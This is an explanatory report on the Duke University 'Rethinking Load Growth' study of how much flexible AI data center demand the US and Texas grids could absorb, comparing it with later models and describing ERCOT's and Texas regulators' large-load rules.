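# The Duke University "Rethinking Load Growth" study and flexible AI data centers on the Texas grid

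## What the Duke study asked and how it calculated its answer

In February 2025, four researchers at Duke University in North Carolina published an estimate of how much new electricity demand the existing US power system could serve if the new customers agreed to use less power in the busiest hours of the year. They were thinking mainly of data centers for artificial intelligence. *Rethinking Load Growth* (Norris, Profeta and colleagues, 2025) estimated that the system could serve 98 gigawatts (GW) of new demand across nearly the whole country, if the new customers gave up 0.5% of the electricity they would use running at full power all year. About 10 GW of that total is in the area served by the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs the grid and wholesale market for most of Texas. For comparison, total US demand peaked at 759 GW in July 2025, according to the American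 Public Power Association.

Tyler Norris, the lead author, was then a PhD student at Duke's Nicholas School of the Environment and had worked in the energy sector for more than a decade. The Nicholas Institute's *Three Key Takeaways* (2025), Duke's release for the study, lists three co-authors: Tim Profeta, a senior fellow at the institute; Dalia Patiño-Echeverri, an associate professor at the Nicholas School; and Adam Cowie-Haskell, a graduate student there. After the study, Norris became Head of Market Innovation on Google's Advanced Energy team, according to DISTRIBUTECH's *Tyler Norris*, a conference profile. Google builds data centers and stands to gain from faster grid connections.

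Norris told Latitude Media's podcast *Catalyst* that the idea came from talks with utility regulators in the Southeast in the autumn of 2024. The regulators had heard that data centers were completely inflexible, and were planning to supply every data center with full power at all times. Meanwhile, an advisory board to the US Secretary of Energy had recommended flexible data centers, and the Electric Power Research Institute, an industry research body, had started a program to demonstrate them. The Duke team set out to quantify the value of that flexibility.

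### Long waits for grids that stand partly idle

When the study came out, some utilities reported waits of seven to ten years for large new customers, partly because transformers that took less than a year to arrive in 2020 took two to five years by mid-2024. Developers in some regions still wait as long as seven years, according to Majkut, Garcia and Gilchrist in *Large Load Reform*, a mid-2026 review from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Osmonbekov (2026), in *AI wants electricity now. The electric grid needs years to catch up*, reports that the North American Electric Reliability Corporation expects summer peak demand to grow by more than 224 GW in ten years, 69% more growth than it had projected a year earlier.

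Yet much of the equipment on these grids is little used for most of the year. Peak demand is the highest demand on a grid over a given period, and planners size power plants and lines to meet it, even if it lasts only a few hours in a heat wave or cold snap. Load factor, which is average demand divided by peak demand, measures how much of that capacity is used on average. Across the 22 grids in the Duke study, it ranged from 43% to 61%, with an average of 53%. At that average, a grid with a peak of 100 GW would carry about 53 GW in an average hour.

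Planners also hold generating capacity above the expected peak, in case a plant or line fails when demand is high. The federal Energy Information Administration, or EIA, expresses this reserve margin as a percentage of expected peak demand. A region that expects a peak of 100 GW and has 115 GW available has a reserve margin of 15%.

A new data center normally asks for firm service, meaning that it can draw full power at all times. Planners then have to assume that it will do so even when the grid is most strained. Meeting that demand tends to require new transformers, lines and substation equipment, which can delay the connection. Curtailment can reduce this delay. The customer temporarily draws less from the grid by computing less, moving work to another time or place, or switching to its own generators or batteries. If planners can count on these cuts, they may be able to connect the customer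 before the upgrades are finished and move it to firm service afterward. Rob Gramlich, president of the consulting firm Grid Strategies, told Osmonbekov that customers face much the same choice between waiting years for full service and accepting a provisional connection that the utility can interrupt when the grid is strained.

For decades, utilities have run demand response programs that pay customers to use less power at peak times. The Duke proposal differs in timing, Norris told Latitude Media. Most demand response customers started with firm service, so planners built for their full demand, and the customers agreed to cuts later. Under the Duke proposal, customers would agree to cuts at the planning stage, before anyone builds anything.

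### The calculation, step by step

The method contains no power plants and no wires. It runs entirely on records of hourly demand.

Norris and colleagues took those records from the EIA for January 1, 2016 through December 31, 2024. They cover 22 balancing authorities, including ERCOT, each of which keeps supply and demand equal in one area of the grid. Together, these authorities account for about 95% of peak load in the continental United States. The team filled gaps by interpolation and corrected spikes that looked like reporting errors.

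Next, the researchers found each balancing authority's highest summer and winter demand in the nine years. These seasonal peak thresholds serve as ceilings on total demand, on the reasoning that a grid that has already served 85 GW on a summer afternoon can do it again. The summer threshold also applies to April, May, September and October, and the winter threshold to March and November. Having two ceilings is stricter than having one. If a grid has reached 85 GW in August but only 70 GW in January, the calculation caps total winter demand at 70 GW.

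The team then added a constant new load, L, to every hour of the record. Wherever the total went over the threshold, the new load had to give up the excess:

curtailment in an hour = max(0, demand + L − threshold)

The "max" only means that a negative result counts as zero. Suppose the threshold is 85 GW, the new load is 10 GW, and existing demand over three hours is 70, 80 and 83 GW:

| Existing demand | Demand with new load | Cut required | Share of new load cut |
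| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 70 GW | 80 GW | 0 GW | 0% |
| 80 GW | 90 GW | 5 GW | 50% |
| 83 GW | 93 GW | 8 GW | 80% |

The last column shows the curtailment depth. Over the three hours, the new load is cut by a total of 13 gigawatt-hours (GWh). At full power for all 8,760 hours of a year, it would use 87,600 GWh, so this afternoon's curtailment is about 0.015% of its yearly maximum. A limit of 0.5% would allow 438 GWh of curtailment a year, or roughly 34 such afternoons.

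If L rises to 12 GW, the cuts become 0, 7 and 10 GW, or 17 GWh in all. The new load has grown by 20%, but the energy it loses has grown by 31%. Each added gigawatt leaves less room for the next, so the share of energy lost climbs as L grows. Any limit on that share is therefore met exactly by only one value of L.

To find that value, the authors defined the curtailment rate for a year as the energy curtailed, divided by L × 8,760. They calculated the rate separately for each of the nine years, took the average, and looked for the L that satisfies

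average of the nine yearly curtailment rates = chosen limit

A standard root-finding routine from SciPy, a Python library, tries values of L until the two sides of the equation match. "Rethinking Load Growth" calls the result "curtailment-enabled headroom", the constant new load that fits under past seasonal peaks at a given curtailment rate.

"Rethinking Load Growth" repeats the calculation for curtailment limits of 0.25%, 0.5%, 1% and 5%, guided by the requirements of existing programs. Two interruptible-power programs in California, for example, cap interruptions at 180 hours a year, about 2% of all hours. Norris told Latitude Media that the team had planned to start at 1%, but it added the two lower limits because the first results were so large.

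The curtailment rate measures energy, not hours. A rate of 0.5% equals about 44 hours of complete shutdown a year, but most cuts are partial, so they spread over many more hours. The rate is also an average over the nine years from 2016 to 2024, and it can be much higher in a year of extreme weather. On a grid where demand grew steadily over that period, the early years pull the average down.

Under this formula, the whole new load has to come off the grid in the hour that set the seasonal record, because existing demand alone reaches the threshold. A data center that plans to keep running on batteries or generators through that hour needs enough capacity to supply its full load.

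### What it found for the country

| Curtailment rate | Headroom, 22 balancing authorities | Hours a year with any cut | Hours a year with more than half the load cut | Average length of a cut |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25% | 76 GW | 85 | 12 | 1.7 hours |
| 0.5% | 98 GW | 177 | 22 | 2.1 hours |
| 1% | 126 GW | 366 | 43 | 2.5 hours |
| 5% | 215 GW | 1,848 | 204 | 4.5 hours |

The hours and durations are averages across the balancing authorities. At least half of the new load keeps running in 88% of the curtailed hours, and at least three quarters keeps running in 60% of them. At the 0.5% limit, dividing the energy lost by the number of curtailed hours gives an average cut of about a quarter of the new load. The typical event is therefore a cut of around 25% for two hours, though a few are much deeper. The deeper cuts matter most for reliability because they come when existing demand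 is closest to its record.

Quadrupling the curtailment rate from 0.25% to 1% increases the headroom by only about two thirds, so most of the gain comes from the first 0.25%. The study drew so much attention because the curtailment looks tiny compared with the capacity it frees.

Headroom varies a good deal between grids. PJM, which runs the grid in much of the mid-Atlantic region, has the most at the 0.5% limit, 18 GW, largely because it is so big. Relative to its size, a grid tends to have more headroom if it has a lower load factor, which is its average demand divided by its peak. On a grid with a record peak of 100 GW, a new 20 GW load can run without cuts whenever existing demand is at or below 80 GW. If the grid averages 50 GW, that probably covers nearly the whole year. If it averages 75 GW, demand passes 80 GW far more often, and the new load has to be cut each time.

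Norris and colleagues checked this across their 22 cases by comparing each grid's headroom, as a share of its peak, with its load factor in the season when most of its curtailment would fall. At a curtailment limit of 5%, load factor explained 86% of the variation in headroom. At 0.5% it explained only 48%. I would expect the weaker fit

A load factor describes a whole season, while a 0.5% limit depends on the few hundred hours when demand is closest to its record, and two grids with the same average demand can have very different peaks.

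The season of curtailment also varies by grid. At the 1% limit, 92% of California's curtailed hours would fall in winter, when demand there is fairly even (a load factor of 76%). For Arizona Public Service, a desert utility with a low load factor, 92% would fall in summer.

### Limits in both directions

"Rethinking Load Growth" describes its result as a first-order estimate of generating capacity that "cannot be taken as an accurate estimate" of the load a system can add. Three of the reasons it gives suggest that the true headroom is smaller.

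The most serious omission is transmission. A data center can stay under the grid-wide ceiling in every hour and still overload the lines or the substation that serve it. Checking for this requires a power flow simulation, which traces electricity through the actual network, and the team did not run one. When the host of Latitude Media's podcast pressed Norris for a number, he guessed that network limits might reduce the study's estimate by something like 10%. He added that there was no way to know without modeling it, so the guess should carry very little weight.

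"Rethinking Load Growth" also leaves out timing within the day. Power plants need hours to start, can raise their output only so fast, and in some cases must stay on once they are running. If large customers are slow to cut their power use, the operator needs extra reserves, and if they cut it very fast, they can disturb the voltage nearby.

The third reason is that, as wind and solar power grow, the risk of shortages is shifting to hours when demand is below its record but output has fallen, such as a summer evening after sunset. In those hours, the formula can show room for new demand that the available plants cannot supply. A ceiling based on past peaks was a fair stand-in for risk when shortages threatened mainly at peak demand.

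Other simplifications lower the headroom estimate. The ceiling is the highest demand each grid has served, but planners hold a reserve margin above it. Counting that capacity would raise the headroom, though a new customer might not be able to use all of it safely, because the reserve exists to cover breakdowns and weather worse than anything in the nine-year record. The data cleaning may also have removed a few genuine peaks, which would set some thresholds too low.

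"Rethinking Load Growth" also assumes that the new load never varies. Real data centers draw less than their maximum much of the time; Norris cited estimates of average use from 50% to about 85%. A load running below full power when the grid peaks has less to cut, so assuming a constant load overstates the energy lost. But when Norris and colleagues discussed the study's limitations at a webinar on February 19, 2025, they listed varying demand as having effects in both directions. It reduces the energy lost, but that loss can be a larger share of what the customer actually uses, and an unpredictable load is harder to plan around.

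The study cannot show that these errors cancel out. It concedes that the potential might be overstated but argues that it is large enough to deserve closer study. It also warns readers not to conclude that the United States can meet its near- and medium-term demand without new peaking plants or a larger grid. Accounts of the headline number did not always include this warning. The Nicholas Institute's own release described adding nearly 100 GW "with minimal impact" and did not mention transmission limits, while the trade publication Utility Dive reported that the study left out both transmission constraints and a reserve margin. In *Rethinking Load Growth*, a talk to a New England consumer group six weeks after the study's publication, Norris (2025) presented flexibility as a near-term way to bridge the gap until new transmission and generation arrive.

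## The ERCOT figures and how they fare in later models

Norris and colleagues calculated headroom for the Texas grid of 6.5 GW at a curtailment rate of 0.25%, 10.0 GW at 0.5% and 14.7 GW at 1%. The table also shows how much energy each load would lose in a year.

| Curtailment rate | Headroom in ERCOT | Energy cut per year | Load added since the row above | Curtailment rate on the added load |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
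| 0.25% | 6.5 GW | 142 GWh | 6.5 GW | 0.25% |
| 0.5% | 10.0 GW | 438 GWh | 3.5 GW | about 1% |
| 1% | 14.7 GW | 1,288 GWh | 4.7 GW | about 2% |

The last column comes from subtraction. Going from 10 to 14.7 GW adds 850 GWh of curtailment, about 2% of what the extra 4.7 GW could use in a year.

Who loses that energy depends on the rules for sharing cuts. If all the new data centers cut in proportion to their size, the rate for the first 10 GW doubles from 0.5% to 1% because others connected later. If the newest customers have to cut first, the first 10 GW stays at 0.5% and the later data centers lose 2%.

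At the national average depth of about 25% (43.8 full-load hours spread over 177 hours), 10 GW of load in Texas would typically be cut by 2.5 GW, though ERCOT's own average could be higher or lower. The national depth is 26% at the 0.25% limit and 24% at the 1% limit, so a looser limit mostly adds hours of curtailment, with little change in average depth.

### Most of the cuts fall in the latest years

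The study's nine-year averaging matters a great deal in Texas because demand there grew fast while the ceilings stayed fixed. ERCOT's *Yearly Peak Demand Records* (2025) lists new records of 71.1 GW in 2016, 73.5 GW in 2018, 74.8 GW in 2019, 80.1 GW in 2022 and 85.5 GW in 2023. Demand set no record in 2017, 2020 or 2021. It reached 85.2 GW in August 2024, according to ERCOT's *Monthly Operational Overview (August 2025)* (2025).

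Under a summer ceiling of 85.5 GW, a new 10 GW load has to cut its use only when existing demand passes 75.5 GW. Summer demand never got that high before 2022, so all the summer curtailment behind the 10 GW figure falls in 2022, 2023 and 2024. The six earlier summers, which had none, lower the nine-year average of 0.5%. If all the curtailment, not just the summer portion, fell in those three years, their average rate would be 1.5%, or 1,314 GWh a year instead of 438.

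This is an inference from the published method and ERCOT's peaks, not a result that Norris and colleagues report. ERCOT's list has no winter peaks, and some of the cuts may have occurred during cold spells before 2022, which would lower the 1.5%. But demand peaked lower in 2022 than in 2023 or 2024, so the rate in the last two years could well be higher than the three-year average.

For the 6.5 GW load, cuts begin when existing demand passes 79 GW, and the 0.25% average becomes 0.75% in each of the three years. So if Texas wanted to hold curtailment to 0.5% in a year like 2023, it would probably have less than 6.5 GW of headroom. The study's appendix plots each year separately, but the headline figures are averages.

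The ceiling is now out of date. Demand reached 91.1 GW on July 22, 2026, according to ERCOT's *Monthly Operational Overview (July 2026)* (2026). That is 5.6 GW above the 2023 record. Even shutting down all of the new load that afternoon would not have kept demand under the old ceiling.

Yet the grid had enough power. S&P Global reported that solar plants supplied nearly 29 GW over the peak hour, up from nearly 10 GW at the August 2023 peak. Batteries were charging, and real-time prices in northern Texas stayed below $30 per megawatt-hour (MWh). A past peak is therefore a crude estimate of the most demand ERCOT can serve, at least during daylight.

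Raising the ceiling to 91.1 GW would not automatically increase the headroom, because demand has risen in other hours too. Mey (2026), in *Weekly average load in ERCOT continues near record high*, reported an average of 74.5 GW for the busiest week of August 2026, against a previous record of 70.0 GW in 2023. Each average is about 82% of that year's peak, so demand in the busiest week has risen roughly in proportion to the peak. Some of the headroom is also already committed. By July 2026, ERCOT had approved 9.5 GW of large loads to start drawing power but had observed only 4.4 GW of it in operation.

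Some customers' flexibility has also already lowered the recorded peaks. Texas divides much of its transmission costs according to each customer's demand in the grid's peak hour each month from June to September. Large customers typically cut their use when they expect such an hour, as Grid Status' *Another Record Bites the Dust* describes. The Duke ceiling therefore partly reflects flexibility that Texas already had.

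### A national model with power plants and batteries

*Siting and Curtailment Depth Limit the Grid Headroom* (Johnson, Blanford and Bistline, 2026) estimates headroom with a model that includes the power plants missing from the Duke calculation. Johnson and Blanford work at the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), and Bistline is at the company Watershed and at MIT. Their model, US-REGEN, divides the continental United States into 16 regions and calculates the cheapest way to meet demand in every hour of 2024 with power plants, batteries, trade between regions and curtailment.

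The main runs kept all plants and batteries at their 2024 level, about 1,240 GW, and added 10 to 150 GW of constant new load. Curtailment cost $100,000 per MWh, so the model used it only when nothing else could balance the grid. The model could also place the new load wherever it needed the least curtailment.

Johnson and colleagues' most important assumption is that every region had exactly the reserve margin it needed in 2024. Without new plants, a region can then serve more load only if the new load cuts its use in the tightest hour or batteries shift their discharge to that hour. Only Texas, California and Mountain-South had more than 1 GW of battery output that could shift this way. The model put 90% of the first 10 GW of new load in those three regions, and nobody had to curtail. With more load, the batteries run out of energy before the tight hours are over, and by 50 GW they cannot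 make room for any more.

| New load nationwide | Energy cut | Hours a year with any cut | Hours with more than half the load cut | Average length of a cut | Grids with a cut deeper than 90% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25 GW | under 0.1% | 2 | under 1 | 2 hours | 7 of 16 |
| 50 GW | under 0.1% | 16 | 4 | 3 hours | 14 of 16 |
| 100 GW | 0.5% | 146 | 26 | 5 hours | 15 of 16 |
| 150 GW | 1.5% | 459 | 82 | 6 hours | 15 of 16 |
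| Duke study, 98 GW | 0.5% | 177 | 22 | 2.1 hours | all 22, by its formula |

The two studies' results near 100 GW are close, even though their methods are very different. They disagree mainly about duration. In the EPRI study's 100 GW case, the average cut lasts five hours, and the longest lasts 43 hours in the worst region. A data center with two hours of batteries would get through the typical cut in the Duke study but not in the EPRI study.

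Johnson and colleagues focus mainly on how deep the cuts are. At 50 GW nationwide, 14 of the 16 regions need a cut deeper than 90% in at least one hour, even though the energy lost over the year is tiny. This is consistent with the Duke study, whose formula takes the whole new load off the grid in the record hour. Their abstract says existing estimates "report only annual curtailed electricity," which is not quite fair, because Norris and colleagues also gave hours, durations and the share of hours in which most of the load keeps running. But Norris and colleagues did not spell out the deepest cut, which determines what a data center has to buy. A 0.25% curtailment rate could mean one 22-hour outage or 175 hours of 12.5% cuts. An operator that covers the deepest cuts with on-site power may end up building the capacity that the grid avoided.

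Khanal, Roh and colleagues (2026) modeled PJM and South Korea in *Shift or curtail?* and found that curtailment saved the system less when they limited how deep and how long each cut could be.

The EPRI study finds that new data centers in Texas would need little curtailment. It projects 49 GW of new data center demand nationally between 2024 and 2030, located where developers have announced projects. About 40% goes to Texas and the South Atlantic region, which includes Virginia. The South Atlantic gets about 13 GW, which leaves roughly 7 GW for Texas. With the 2024 generating fleet, that load would have to give up about 0.2% of its energy, compared with 0.25% in the Duke study for nearly the same load, 6.5 GW.

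The match with the Duke figure is partly luck, because EPRI modeled only 2024, one of the years in which the Duke method would produce far more curtailment than its nine-year average. Two features of EPRI's model lower its figure. Batteries cover some of the hours when supply is tight, and the reserve requirement binds when demand minus wind and solar output is highest, so total demand can exceed its previous record on a sunny afternoon without forcing curtailment.

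Johnson and colleagues also list Texas among six regions that cannot serve their announced load within a curtailment limit of 0.1%. Texas would meet the lowest limit in the Duke study, which was 0.25%. Data centers in the South Atlantic, by contrast, would lose about 2% of their energy, spread over more than 550 hours a year.

The ceiling also affects their national conclusion. They write that the roughly 100 GW industry advocates now cite is about twice what their idealized cases reach within practical limits. But their 100 GW case has the same 0.5% curtailment as the Duke study. They get half the headroom because they judge so many hours of deep cuts to be impractical. That judgment may be right, but the model does not establish it.

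### Is the EPRI result an upper bound?

Johnson and colleagues say several times that their headroom estimates are upper bounds, because each of their simplifications makes the headroom look larger. This is true of most of them. The model leaves out transmission within regions, plant start-up times, and any weather worse than that of 2024, and it has perfect information about the hours ahead.

The reserve margin assumption lowers the headroom estimate, because a region with more power plants than it needed in 2024 had room for new load that the model counts as zero. The paper's methods section says this, but its list of caveats puts the same assumption among those that increase headroom. The study also leaves out flexible demand from factories and electric vehicles, which could make more room for data centers. The estimate could therefore be too high or too low, because the study's assumptions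 are optimistic about wires and operations and pessimistic about spare plants.

The assumption fits Texas especially poorly. ERCOT has no capacity market and relies on prices to attract enough plants, so the reserve requirement there is largely a modeling choice. The 2024 fleet is also well out of date compared with the one that met the July 2026 peak.

### Where the load connects

Johnson and colleagues think leaving out transmission within regions is probably the largest source of overestimation in their results. Other researchers have tested how much this omission matters in Texas, but none has recalculated the Duke figure using ERCOT's actual network.

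In *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices*, Zhou, Xia and colleagues (2026) placed 5 GW of data centers at six locations in turn in a simplified ERCOT network. They simulated May to October using five years of weather. With no new plants or lines, the grid failed to serve 34.5 GWh of demand per season when the data centers were in Houston, 5,600 GWh when they were in Abilene, in west-central Texas, and 18,700 GWh when they were in Childress, in the Panhandle.

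The data centers in this model cannot cut their own use, but the unserved energy roughly indicates how much curtailment each place would need. At the 90% utilization that Zhou and colleagues assumed, 5 GW of data centers would use about 19,800 GWh over the season. The unserved energy is about 0.2% of that in Houston, 28% in Abilene and 95% in Childress. Curtailment on the scale of the Duke study could plausibly cover the shortfall in Houston. It would hardly help in Childress, because the lines cannot deliver the power in most hours, regardless of demand elsewhere in Texas. Even 0.5 GW of data centers there left 496 GWh unserved, about a quarter of what they would use.

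Putting 5 GW in one place is a harsh test, and smaller projects have more options. In *Flexibility-Aware Framework for Efficient Planner-Initiated Siting of Data Center*, Kim, Dong and Xie (2026) tested single data centers at many points on a synthetic Texas grid with 2,000 connection points. Researchers use synthetic grids because the details of the real one are confidential. To qualify, a site had to keep working in at least 95% of the cases in which one line or generator failed, and then pass a simulation of the power market.

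| Operation of the data center | Qualifying sites at 1 GW | Qualifying sites at 2 GW |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Constant load | 193 | 57 |
| 15% cut in four late-afternoon and evening hours | 226 | 68 |
| 20% of load moved out of those hours | 210 | 69 |

Flexibility increased the number of sites by 9% to 21%, while doubling the size of the data center removed about 70% of them. Location and size therefore mattered much more than flexibility, although the cuts in this test were shallow compared with those in the Duke study, and deeper shifts increased the number of sites further. Kim and colleagues also tested the 20 sites with the lowest average power prices, where a developer might look first, and none could reliably take 1 GW. Because they added one data center at a time, the counts do not show how many gigawatts the sites could take together.

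The closest figure to such a total comes from *Machine learning-guided real-time AC optimal transmission switching* (2026), a paper on software that reroutes power by switching lines. As a difficult test for the software, the paper includes a synthetic Texas grid with data centers at 149 points in ten metropolitan clusters, chosen to follow announced projects. It raises the load to 9.1 GW, where the network is highly stressed but still workable. This is close to the Duke figure of 10 GW, and closer still to the 9 GW that would remain if network limits took off something like 10%, as Norris guessed they might. The result is only weak confirmation because it describes a single operating point on a synthetic grid, but it suggests that a load spread over many sites fits far more easily than one concentrated behind a weak line.

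### New plants, emissions and prices

Even where the existing grid can carry the load, its older plants have to run more. Johnson and colleagues compared their frozen fleet with a version in which developers could build new plants for the same load. With the frozen fleet, wholesale energy prices were 4% higher at 75 GW of new load and 28% higher at 150 GW. Generating the extra power also emitted more carbon dioxide, mainly because existing coal plants ran more. Allowing new construction lowered emissions per unit of added supply by up to 24%.

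The frozen fleet was still cheaper overall because the savings on construction exceeded the added fuel cost. But this comparison leaves out the lost computing, the on-site power that data centers would need during cuts, and the emissions of any backup generators. In Texas, existing gas plants would generate most of the extra electricity.

The Nicholas Institute's *Key Takeaways* (2026) summarizes Duke's follow-up, a February 2026 report in which Martin Ross and Jackson Ewing modeled investment over the next decade. In their model, flexible data centers reduced construction of new combined-cycle gas plants, which are efficient and run for much of the year, by 10% to 50%. The low end assumes that data centers avoid only 1% of peak hours. In most scenarios, the power system saved $40 billion to $150 billion over the decade, and retail prices fell by 0.5% to 2.8%. Emissions could rise at first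 if existing fossil fuel plants ran more, but were generally lower in the long term. These figures are national, and the summary includes none for ERCOT.

Ross and Ewing found lower prices with flexibility, while Johnson and colleagues at EPRI found higher ones, but they made different comparisons. Ross and Ewing compared flexible data centers with less flexible ones on a grid that can keep expanding, whereas Johnson and colleagues compared a grid that does not expand with one that does.

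Zhou and colleagues estimated how much inflexible data centers would add to household electricity costs in Texas. They modeled 371 announced projects totaling 38.9 GW by 2030, along with the new power plants and lines needed to serve them. With 2023 weather, household electricity cost 1.64 cents more per kilowatt-hour from May to October, or about $16 a month for a home that uses 1,000 kilowatt-hours. About two thirds of the increase came from higher wholesale prices and the rest from transmission charges. With weather from other years, the increase ranged from 1.28 to 2.26 cents. Allowing new gas plants next to the data centers reduced the increase with 2023 weather to 0.92 cents. These estimates exclude winter, and Zhou and colleagues do not present them as forecasts of actual bills.

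They also modeled the wholesale increase with a quarter of the announced load, 9.7 GW, which is almost exactly the Duke headroom for ERCOT. The increase was still 0.67 cents, compared with 1.12 cents for the full load. They did not test how much of this increase flexibility could avoid. After the grid expansion, prices passed ERCOT's $5,000 cap somewhere on the network for only three to nine hours per season. Data centers could reduce the need for new plants by using less power in those hours, but most of the wholesale increase came from the higher cost of generating more power, which they would still need for the rest of the season.

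## How grid operators and regulators responded

ERCOT was working on flexible connections well before the Duke study. On March 25, 2022, it put an interim process for large new customers into effect. According to "Rethinking Load Growth," the process covered customers that wanted to connect within two years, and ERCOT proposed studying some of them as flexible so they might connect more megawatts. The study also quotes a 2024 statement in which ERCOT called having more loads take part in market dispatch "the optimal solution for grid reliability."

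ERCOT does not appear to have commented publicly on the study. Texas has since adopted several rules for large loads in response to a 2025 state law and an overwhelming number of connection requests. There is no evidence that the study led to these rules.

### How ERCOT dispatches a load

ERCOT wanted more customers to become controllable load resources (CLRs), a category it created in 2014. ERCOT can turn a CLR's electricity use up or down through its market, much as it does a power plant's output. According to *The Texas Flex* (Rhodes and Weber, 2026), a program called Security Constrained Economic Dispatch looks every five minutes for the cheapest way to meet demand without overloading any line. It considers the prices offered, operating limits and how fast each plant or load can change its level, then sends each one a target.

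Suppose the lines into an area can carry 1,000 MW, ordinary customers there use 800 MW, and a data center registered as a CLR wants 300 MW. The program can get the missing 100 MW from a local power plant or lower the data center's target to 200 MW, whichever costs less, and it recalculates five minutes later. The customer has to send ERCOT live readings, pass qualification tests and follow its targets. In return, the customer can earn money from the energy market and from selling reserves.

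When ERCOT dispatches controllable load resources (CLRs), it accounts for the network limits that the Duke calculation leaves out. It can reduce a CLR's power use even on a mild April night if a nearby transmission line is at its limit.

Texas has long treated power plants this way. ERCOT lets them connect before the grid can carry their full output, then curtails them when lines are full. In 2025, transmission limits reduced wind farms' output by about 4.7% and solar plants' by 5.7%. Curtailment could be much more expensive for a data center, which loses computing, than for a wind farm, which usually loses electricity worth tens of dollars per megawatt-hour. Rhodes and Weber cite a study in which some Texas customers valued a lost megawatt-hour at up to about $667,000, more than 130 times ERCOT's $5,000 price cap. A data center that valued electricity anywhere near that highly would want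 batteries or generators to take over when ERCOT lowers its target.

### What Texas requires and offers

Senate Bill 6, which the Texas Legislature passed in 2025, generally applies to new or expanded sites above 75 MW. Developers of these sites must pay higher study fees, commit money to the transmission they need, and disclose any similar request elsewhere in the state. Developers often request power in several places but build in only one, so these rules should shorten the queue of power requests.

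The law's most contentious provision, which critics call the "kill switch", requires utilities serving certain new large customers to have equipment and procedures to curtail those customers' power use during or just before forced outages. The law also requires the Public Utility Commission of Texas to have ERCOT create a service for buying demand reductions from large customers through competitive bidding.

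ERCOT is building software to send the emergency instructions. *ERCOT Operations* (Butler, 2026), a presentation by an ERCOT manager, describes a first version for data centers that share a site with a power plant. ERCOT hoped to have this version by June 2026 if the market rules were ready. Later versions would cover sites with backup generation for at least half their load, which would get notice before they had to cut, and volunteers that agree to cut early, within 30 minutes of an instruction. ERCOT would call on the volunteers when its fast-responding reserves fell below 3,100 MW and could not recover within half an hour. In June, ERCOT had not settled the trigger points for the wider system.

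In an early case in July 2026, Texas approved an AI data center next to a wind farm on condition that it cut its power use rapidly in grid emergencies (Wilden 2026, *Texas approves AI data center co-location next to wind farm*). The order also limits the data center's participation in demand response programs.

ERCOT is changing how it studies large loads that want to connect to the grid. It used to study them one at a time, so each new project could invalidate the study of the one before, and developers got stuck in repeated studies. Under the new process, which starts with a round called "Batch Zero", ERCOT studies projects in batches and can assign each project a number of megawatts for each year. Developers then have to sign agreements and commit money or drop out. ERCOT restudies the remaining projects and draws up one transmission plan for all of them.

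Two proposed options would let customers in Batch Zero draw more power before the grid upgrades are finished. A provisional controllable load resource (CLR) would have firm service for part of its load and let ERCOT dispatch the rest. A 500 MW data center might start with 200 MW of firm service and run the other 300 MW whenever the transmission lines had spare capacity. The flexible part would become firm as the upgrades were completed. Under the draft rules, a provisional CLR could not sell reserves, unlike an ordinary CLR.

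The other route is a self-limiting facility, a data center that brings its own generation. ERCOT would cap what the whole site can draw from the grid. With a 200 MW cap and four 100 MW generators, a site could run 600 MW of computing, but if one generator failed, the site would have to cut 100 MW at once or make up the loss with other on-site power.

| Arrangement | When the customer cuts | Who gives the order | What the customer gains |
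| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Emergency curtailment under Senate Bill 6 | During forced outages or just before | ERCOT, with the local utility able to disconnect the site | Nothing extra; this is a condition of service |
| CLR | Whenever the market dispatch requires it | ERCOT, every five minutes | Income from energy and reserves |
| Provisional CLR | The same, for the flexible part of its load, until upgrades are finished | ERCOT, every five minutes | More power sooner, and firm service later |
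| Self-limiting facility | When its own generation cannot keep it under its grid cap | The site's operator, under a cap set by ERCOT | More computing than its grid connection could supply |

The emergency provision does little to create the headroom in the Duke study. If a data center has firm service, planners still have to provide for its full load at the peak, and the provision only affects who loses power first in an emergency. ERCOT might never use it in a quiet year. The study instead models routine cuts that planners count on from the start.

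A provisional controllable load resource (CLR) comes much closer to what Norris and colleagues proposed. But the customer accepts whatever cuts the network requires, so a customer served by a weak line could lose far more than 0.5% of its energy.

The commission approved the Batch Zero rules on June 18, 2026, according to *Texas, facing 438 GW queue, approves initial large-load interconnection process* (Walton, 2026). In July, Rhodes and Weber still described provisional CLRs as proposed and self-limiting facilities as under consideration. In early August, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data center request in the queue. *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue* (Patel, 2026) reported that projects could lose grid access if they failed to disclose their owners, finances, water use and effects on the community. Within a week, several developers had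 committed to the governor's standards and power companies had endorsed the batch process, according to *More Data Center Operators Commit to Abbott's Texas Standards* (Patel, 2026).

Senate Bill 6 also requires the commission to review, by the end of 2026, the transmission charges that large customers can lower by cutting their use in the summer's peak hours. Those hours now fall around 4 to 5 p.m., while supply is tightest between about 7 and 9 p.m., after solar output has gone. A data center can therefore avoid charges without helping much when the grid is short of power. Commission staff have suggested using twelve monthly peaks instead of four, and possibly a minimum charge for large loads, which would reduce what a data center saves by cutting its use at the peak.

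### Could flexible data centers prevent blackouts in 2030?

ERCOT commissioned the consulting firm Aurora Energy Research to estimate what this flexibility might be worth. *Assessment of Resource Adequacy Needs in ERCOT* (2025) applied the weather of a severe December 2022 storm and the hot summer of 2023 to Aurora's projected 2030 grid. It used both ERCOT's 2025 demand forecast, which includes 22 GW of data centers, and Aurora's own lower forecast, which includes 7 GW. In the flexible runs, 60% of data center load could cut its use in response to either high prices or ERCOT's emergency orders.

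| | ERCOT forecast, 22 GW of data centers | Aurora forecast, 7 GW of data centers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Largest shortfall without flexibility, winter storm | 8.4 GW | 8.1 GW |
| Largest shortfall without flexibility, heat wave | 9.7 GW | 8.7 GW |
| Unserved energy in the storm, without and with flexibility | 107 GWh, then 0 | 103 GWh, then 71 GWh |
| Unserved energy in the heat wave, without and with flexibility | 85 GWh, then 0 | 59 GWh, then 26 GWh |

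With 22 GW of data centers, about half of them curtail and no other customers lose power. The worst shortfall is 9.7 GW, or 44% of the data centers' load. With only 7 GW of data centers, blackouts still occur, and in the heat wave, shutting down every data center would not cover the 8.7 GW gap.

Blackouts disappear only in the case with more data centers, probably because Aurora's model builds plants wherever they would be profitable. The higher forecast has 15 GW more data centers, plus faster industrial growth, yet its worst shortfall is only 1 GW larger, so the model must have added a lot of supply to meet the extra demand. When the data centers cut their use, other customers can use that supply.

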